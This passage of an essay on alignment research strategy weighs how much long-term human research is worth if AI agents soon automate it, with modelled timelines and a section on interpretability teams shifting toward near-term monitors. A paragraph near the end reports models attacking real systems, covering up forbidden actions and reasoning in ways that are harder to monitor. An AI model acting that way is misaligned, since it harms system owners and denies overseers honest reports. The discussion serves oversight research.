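The argument implies that slow research has some value even if transformative AI arrives soon, as long as AI can do research for a while first. Nesov therefore wants as much partial progress as possible in the remaining years or months, particularly in agent foundations and decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose). The case for working on interpretability and AI control depends less on this argument, because they are more likely to be useful soon anyway.

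### Who will assign AI to the work

In the replies to Nesov, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that human work on a research program helps only if AI agents later pursue it, which requires a laboratory's leaders to choose the program or defer to AI agents that do. If the leaders don't respect a program, their agents probably won't work on it, and the human work will probably have been wasted. Jurkovic concluded that researchers should put a lot of effort into building credibility and developing a widely accepted explanation of how their program would help. There may also be a period when agents do research well but manage it badly, and companies are eager to hire experts to supervise them. Theorists without recognizable credentials or good relations with the companies could miss that chance.

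John Wentworth, a theoretical alignment researcher, thought laboratory leaders would hardly matter. He reasoned that no company stays far ahead for long, and that outsiders can use AI on any agenda they like if even one company sells access to a nearly frontier model. He advised people to learn how to use AI researchers well.

Lucas Teixeira replied that AI companies have most of the computing power and would keep more of it for their own research once AI could automate that research. Teixeira thought outsiders might still make progress, but too slowly compared with capabilities research. Wentworth doubted that every company would stop selling access to its models, or that alignment research would run short of computing power. Thane Ruthenis then said companies might stop if a model were so useful for cyberattacks that selling it would bring lawsuits and political trouble, or if they could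 earn more by using it to start their own businesses. Ruthenis added that if progress accelerates enough, being 90 days behind the best models could become as bad as having GPT-2 when others have GPT-4.

Events since then partly support both sides. Outsiders can buy a lot of AI labor. Claude cost roughly $4 an hour per agent in Anthropic's August experiment, and at that rate $1 million buys 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. But the OpenAI model that disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture is internal, and Anthropic limited its strongest model's abilities in AI research. A theoretical research program can probably buy as many agents as it can supervise. If it needs the best model in the final year, when much of the added research time comes, it may need help from people inside an AI company.

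### How much of the discount remains

Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter on Nesov's post, accepted that some thought about a problem is better than none, but estimated that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful. The comment includes no derivation of this figure, but it is easy to reach. If there is a one in three chance that anyone assigns AI to the program, and the human groundwork raises the AI's chance of finishing in time by 30 percentage points, the groundwork raises the overall chance of success by 10 points.

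The original calculation valued a thirty-year program at 5 percent of its full worth because it assumed the program would be worthless in 95 percent of possible timelines. If the program keeps even a tenth of its value in those timelines, its total value rises to 14.5 percent, nearly three times as much. This approach follows Forethought's advice to weigh each possible timeline by both its probability and how much the work would achieve in that timeline.

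The people working on this program could spend their time on other things instead. Charbel-Raphaël listed monitoring, interpretability, aligning current language models, and policy as alternatives, and was highly skeptical that agent foundations would add more at the margin. Unfinished theory could even do harm if it is misdirected, because AI might build on the mistake. On this view, people should leave AI less guidance but make it better, perhaps by concentrating on research methods and ways to verify results.

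That objection is serious for agent foundations, where the basic concepts may be confused. Theorists could reduce the danger by recording failed definitions and unresolved disagreements as carefully as they record the theory they favor. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since theorists would like an argument that their work still matters. They do have that motive, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but doesn't show that it is wrong.

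David Manheim defended long-term research for a different reason. He argued that even if something close to human-level AI arrives soon, superintelligence might take much longer, and aligning the earlier AI doesn't necessarily mean we can align superintelligence. People who plan only for the timeline they consider most likely would then neglect work that would be useful on other timelines.

### Leaving problems for the end

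Byrnes (2023), in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, argues against leaving too much safety work for later, though people might prefer to wait for AI's help. Endgame safety is his term for work that people do at the last moment, when they are already experimenting with AI that could get irreversibly out of control. Some work has to wait until then. For example, nobody can check each line of a system's source code for dangerous bugs before the code exists.

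Researchers working just before transformative AI arrives will know more about the systems they have to align, but they will have very little time, because someone less careful may deploy first. Like Soares, Byrnes expects conceptual research to take years no matter how many people join. Winning broad agreement may take years more, and he thinks evolution and plate tectonics gained acceptance partly because stubborn opponents died. Early findings can also influence what kind of AI people build, but once one design is nearly complete, a safer one has little chance of catching up. Late researchers might even discover that the only real fix is to start again with a new design, and have no time to do it.

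AI agents weaken some of these points. Byrnes worried that nobody can quickly hire many good researchers, and that supporting software takes a long time to build and debug. Agents can now do a good deal of both the research and the software work. They are less likely to speed up agreement among people, especially if people have good reason to distrust arguments written by AI.

He also rejects the more extreme idea that people should bring the endgame forward so that this valuable work can start sooner. He says this is basically equivalent to making every alignment researcher hibernate for the years lost. One commenter described a case where hurrying might help. If only three companies had the best models and one was mostly interested in safety, about a third of automated research might go to alignment. If two more large companies and three startups caught up and cared little about safety,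 the share might fall to an eighth. Both shares now look optimistic, since Anthropic, which the commenter had in mind as the company focused on safety, reported that 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety work.

### When people have to do the first part

In the four-date example, AI could speed up every part of an 18-year program. Suppose instead that people have to do the first part at normal speed, and that everything else builds on it. In agent foundations, the first part might be finding the right definitions.

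If that part takes five years, the program's chance of finishing in time stays at 75 percent, because even when T is 10, people finish their part a year before AI help begins.

If the first part takes nine years, AI has only one year to help. At five times the normal speed, that year adds five years of work, so the program completes 14 of the 18 years of work it needs, and its chance of finishing falls back to 50 percent. For the program to finish in time, the first part can take at most eight years. The remaining ten years of work then fit into the last two years before arrival.

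The order matters a great deal. If the same human work comes last, the program still has to wait for people even if AI finishes its part early. The table compares the two orders when T is 10. The overall chances also include the three other arrival dates.

| Years of work only people can do | Work done by year 10 if people do that part first | Overall chance of finishing | Work done by year 10 if people do that part last | Overall chance of finishing |
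|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 75% | 18 | 75% |
| 5 | 18 | 75% | 14.4 | 50% |
| 8 | 18 | 75% | 12 | 50% |
| 9 | 14 | 50% | 11.5 | 50% |

The program has time for eight years of work that only people can do if that work comes at the start, but only six months if it comes at the end. AI help has barely begun at the start, whereas by the end, each month of purely human work uses time in which the program would otherwise make five months of progress.

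People can't do all of their work early, because checking the final result and persuading others to use it come late. But if researchers and companies agree beforehand on what evidence would count as a solution, they will have less to argue about in the last six months. They can also start some of the slow persuasion that Byrnes worries about before the result is finished.

Speeding up the human part helps more than speeding up the part AI can do. The program with nine years of human work fails when T is 10, but it would finish in time if that work were about ten months shorter. Getting the same result from the part AI can do would require cutting four years of work.

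The calculation also shows that when T is 10, people can start a five-year human part at most 18 months late and still finish, but they can't delay an eight-year one at all. If transformative AI arrives 18 months earlier and the period of AI help stays the same length, the effect is the same as starting 18 months late, as in Byrnes's comparison with hibernation.

### What can wait

Jurkovic suggested delaying engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes little effort. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), Africa gave similar advice to a team that both does and funds alignment research. Africa expected that within 6 to 12 months AI would take over nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model or implementing a method from a paper. He expected AI to help much less with formalization, which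 means turning a vague concern into a precise question. He guessed that AI would make people about twice as productive at this, with no sudden jump for at least 18 months.

A good example of formalization is deciding what a language model's "persona" is. It could be a cluster of similar internal states, a hidden factor that explains many of the model's answers, or a stable pattern that the model tends to return to. An agent can run experiments on any of these, but someone first has to decide which one captures the original worry. In three of the five research agendas Africa considered, the researchers said they had not yet found the right precise questions. He recommended that his team concentrate on formalization and on judging which directions matter, and build tools to hand the execution to AI agents.

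Africa's forecast for mathematics was too cautious. He thought AI might automate well-defined theoretical work 6 to 12 months later than experimental machine learning, but eight months after he wrote this, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. As Africa acknowledges, AI could also automate formalization sooner than people expect, particularly if someone finds a good way to check it.

But of the two possible mistakes, waiting for AI is worse. If people do the first five years of work themselves and AI turns out to be capable of it, they have wasted some effort but the program still finishes. If they wait two years for AI to learn the work and it doesn't, the program can't finish in time when T is 10.

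A commenter on Nesov's post thought two things were most worth having before AI takes over the research: a way to verify an approach, so that people can hand it off, and information about whether the approach can work at all. This favors programs where people can attempt the hardest part first, because if that part proves impossible, nobody has to spend AI labor on the rest.

Some work has to start early only because it takes calendar time. Another commenter gave the example of aging research, where scientists have to follow the same people for years. AI may analyze such data very well, but it can't collect ten years of data in one year. People may also prefer not to hand over some work, such as research on how to hide information from AI systems.

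Carlsmith wants to automate easily checked research first and use it to help automate conceptual research. This order for AI is the opposite of the one proposed for people, but the two are compatible because people can work on conceptual research in the meantime. If his plan succeeds, AI will eventually help with some of the work that the example reserves for people.

### Which programs gain the most

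The argument most strongly supports a research program if people can soon finish the part AI can't do, and a large amount of work remains that AI can do quickly. A theoretical program with good definitions and hundreds of theorems still to prove would fit well. A program still looking for its first good definition fits only if people find one in time.

The forum post *desiderata of good problems to hand off to ais* gives five questions for choosing among research programs: how easily people can judge the results, how much of the work can go on in parallel, whether it divides into short tasks, how directly it leads to aligning superintelligence, and whether AI companies can see its value. Short tasks matter because AI learns to do them sooner. Parallel tasks are not always short, since a team can build many datasets at once even if each takes weeks.

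A few years ago, interpretability researchers could explain 40 to 60 percent of some behavior and feel they were making good progress, although the parts that mattered might only have appeared once they had explained 99 percent or more. With thousands of AI agents, people could produce far more of these hard-to-judge results without learning much.

Agent foundations does badly on several of these questions because its central problems block everything else and nobody knows how to divide them. Its value is also hard to explain to companies. The post's example is infra-Bayesianism, a very mathematical theory of how an agent should learn when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world. Even if this were the best route to alignment, its supporters would be unlikely to persuade a company to spend its whole automated alignment research budget on it. They might do better to look for related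 work that companies would accept.

#### Why the ranking may stay the same

A slow program can gain a lot from AI and still be a worse choice than a fast one. Suppose AI adds ten years of research to every program. In the four-date example, the chance of finishing rises from 75 to 100 percent for an eight-year program, from 50 to 75 percent for an 18-year program, and from zero to 25 percent for a 38-year program. Each gains 25 percentage points, so their order doesn't change. If AI adds the same amount of research time to two programs, the one that needs more work can't become more likely to finish than the other.

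AI probably won't help all alignment research programs equally. If it speeds up experiments and proofs but not the search for definitions, empirical programs gain more and slow theoretical programs fall further behind. The slow theoretical programs move up the ranking only if AI helps them more than it helps the others.

However, people may be needed most now on a program that is less likely to finish. If AI can do all of the eight-year program, people could ignore it for two years and it would still finish before all four arrival dates. The 18-year program has a five-year part that people must do, and if they ignored the program for two years, its chance of finishing in time would fall from 75 to 50 percent. Someone who cared only about finishing both programs should therefore work on the 18-year one first.

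This leaves out how the faster program could help in the meantime. Better monitoring might prevent an accident next year or make it safer to use AI for research. Charbel-Raphaël's point about other uses of people's time applies most to work like this. The case for the slower program is strongest when the faster work has little immediate use and AI agents will soon be able to do it anyway.

### Anthropic's interpretability team

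Anthropic's interpretability team recently faced a choice of this kind. Its main goal had long been to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts that people can interpret and describing how the parts work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that over the previous year the team had moved substantially toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

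Part of the reason is that people may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but tools that translate internal activity into text are working better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on these tools, though they aren't reliable enough to be its main defense.

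These are mostly reasons to do the urgent work now, whether or not AI finishes the older agenda later. They would justify the change even if Nesov were right about long-term research. The new monitors could also directly help automated alignment research, because people need a way to notice when an agent is cheating or hiding a mistake.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team reported turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. It chose these problems partly based on what it was especially good at.

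Some researchers think full understanding is closer. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of one well-known image model. Cammarata reports that with ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in the model's size or training data, people can easily interpret at least 99 percent of the neurons in that layer. He proposes studying neurons and circuits directly and running experiments "at agentic scale" to test explanations.

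He calls this a working hypothesis, and understanding individual neurons is still some way from understanding a whole network. But if he is right, agents could do much of the remaining work in large quantities, so Anthropic's team may lose little by postponing it. The team would lose more by postponing the question of what counts as a complete explanation of a network, because the agents would need an answer to tell whether they had finished. The team still does some work on such questions. Lindsey says it is also pursuing new ways to describe how models think at different levels of abstraction.
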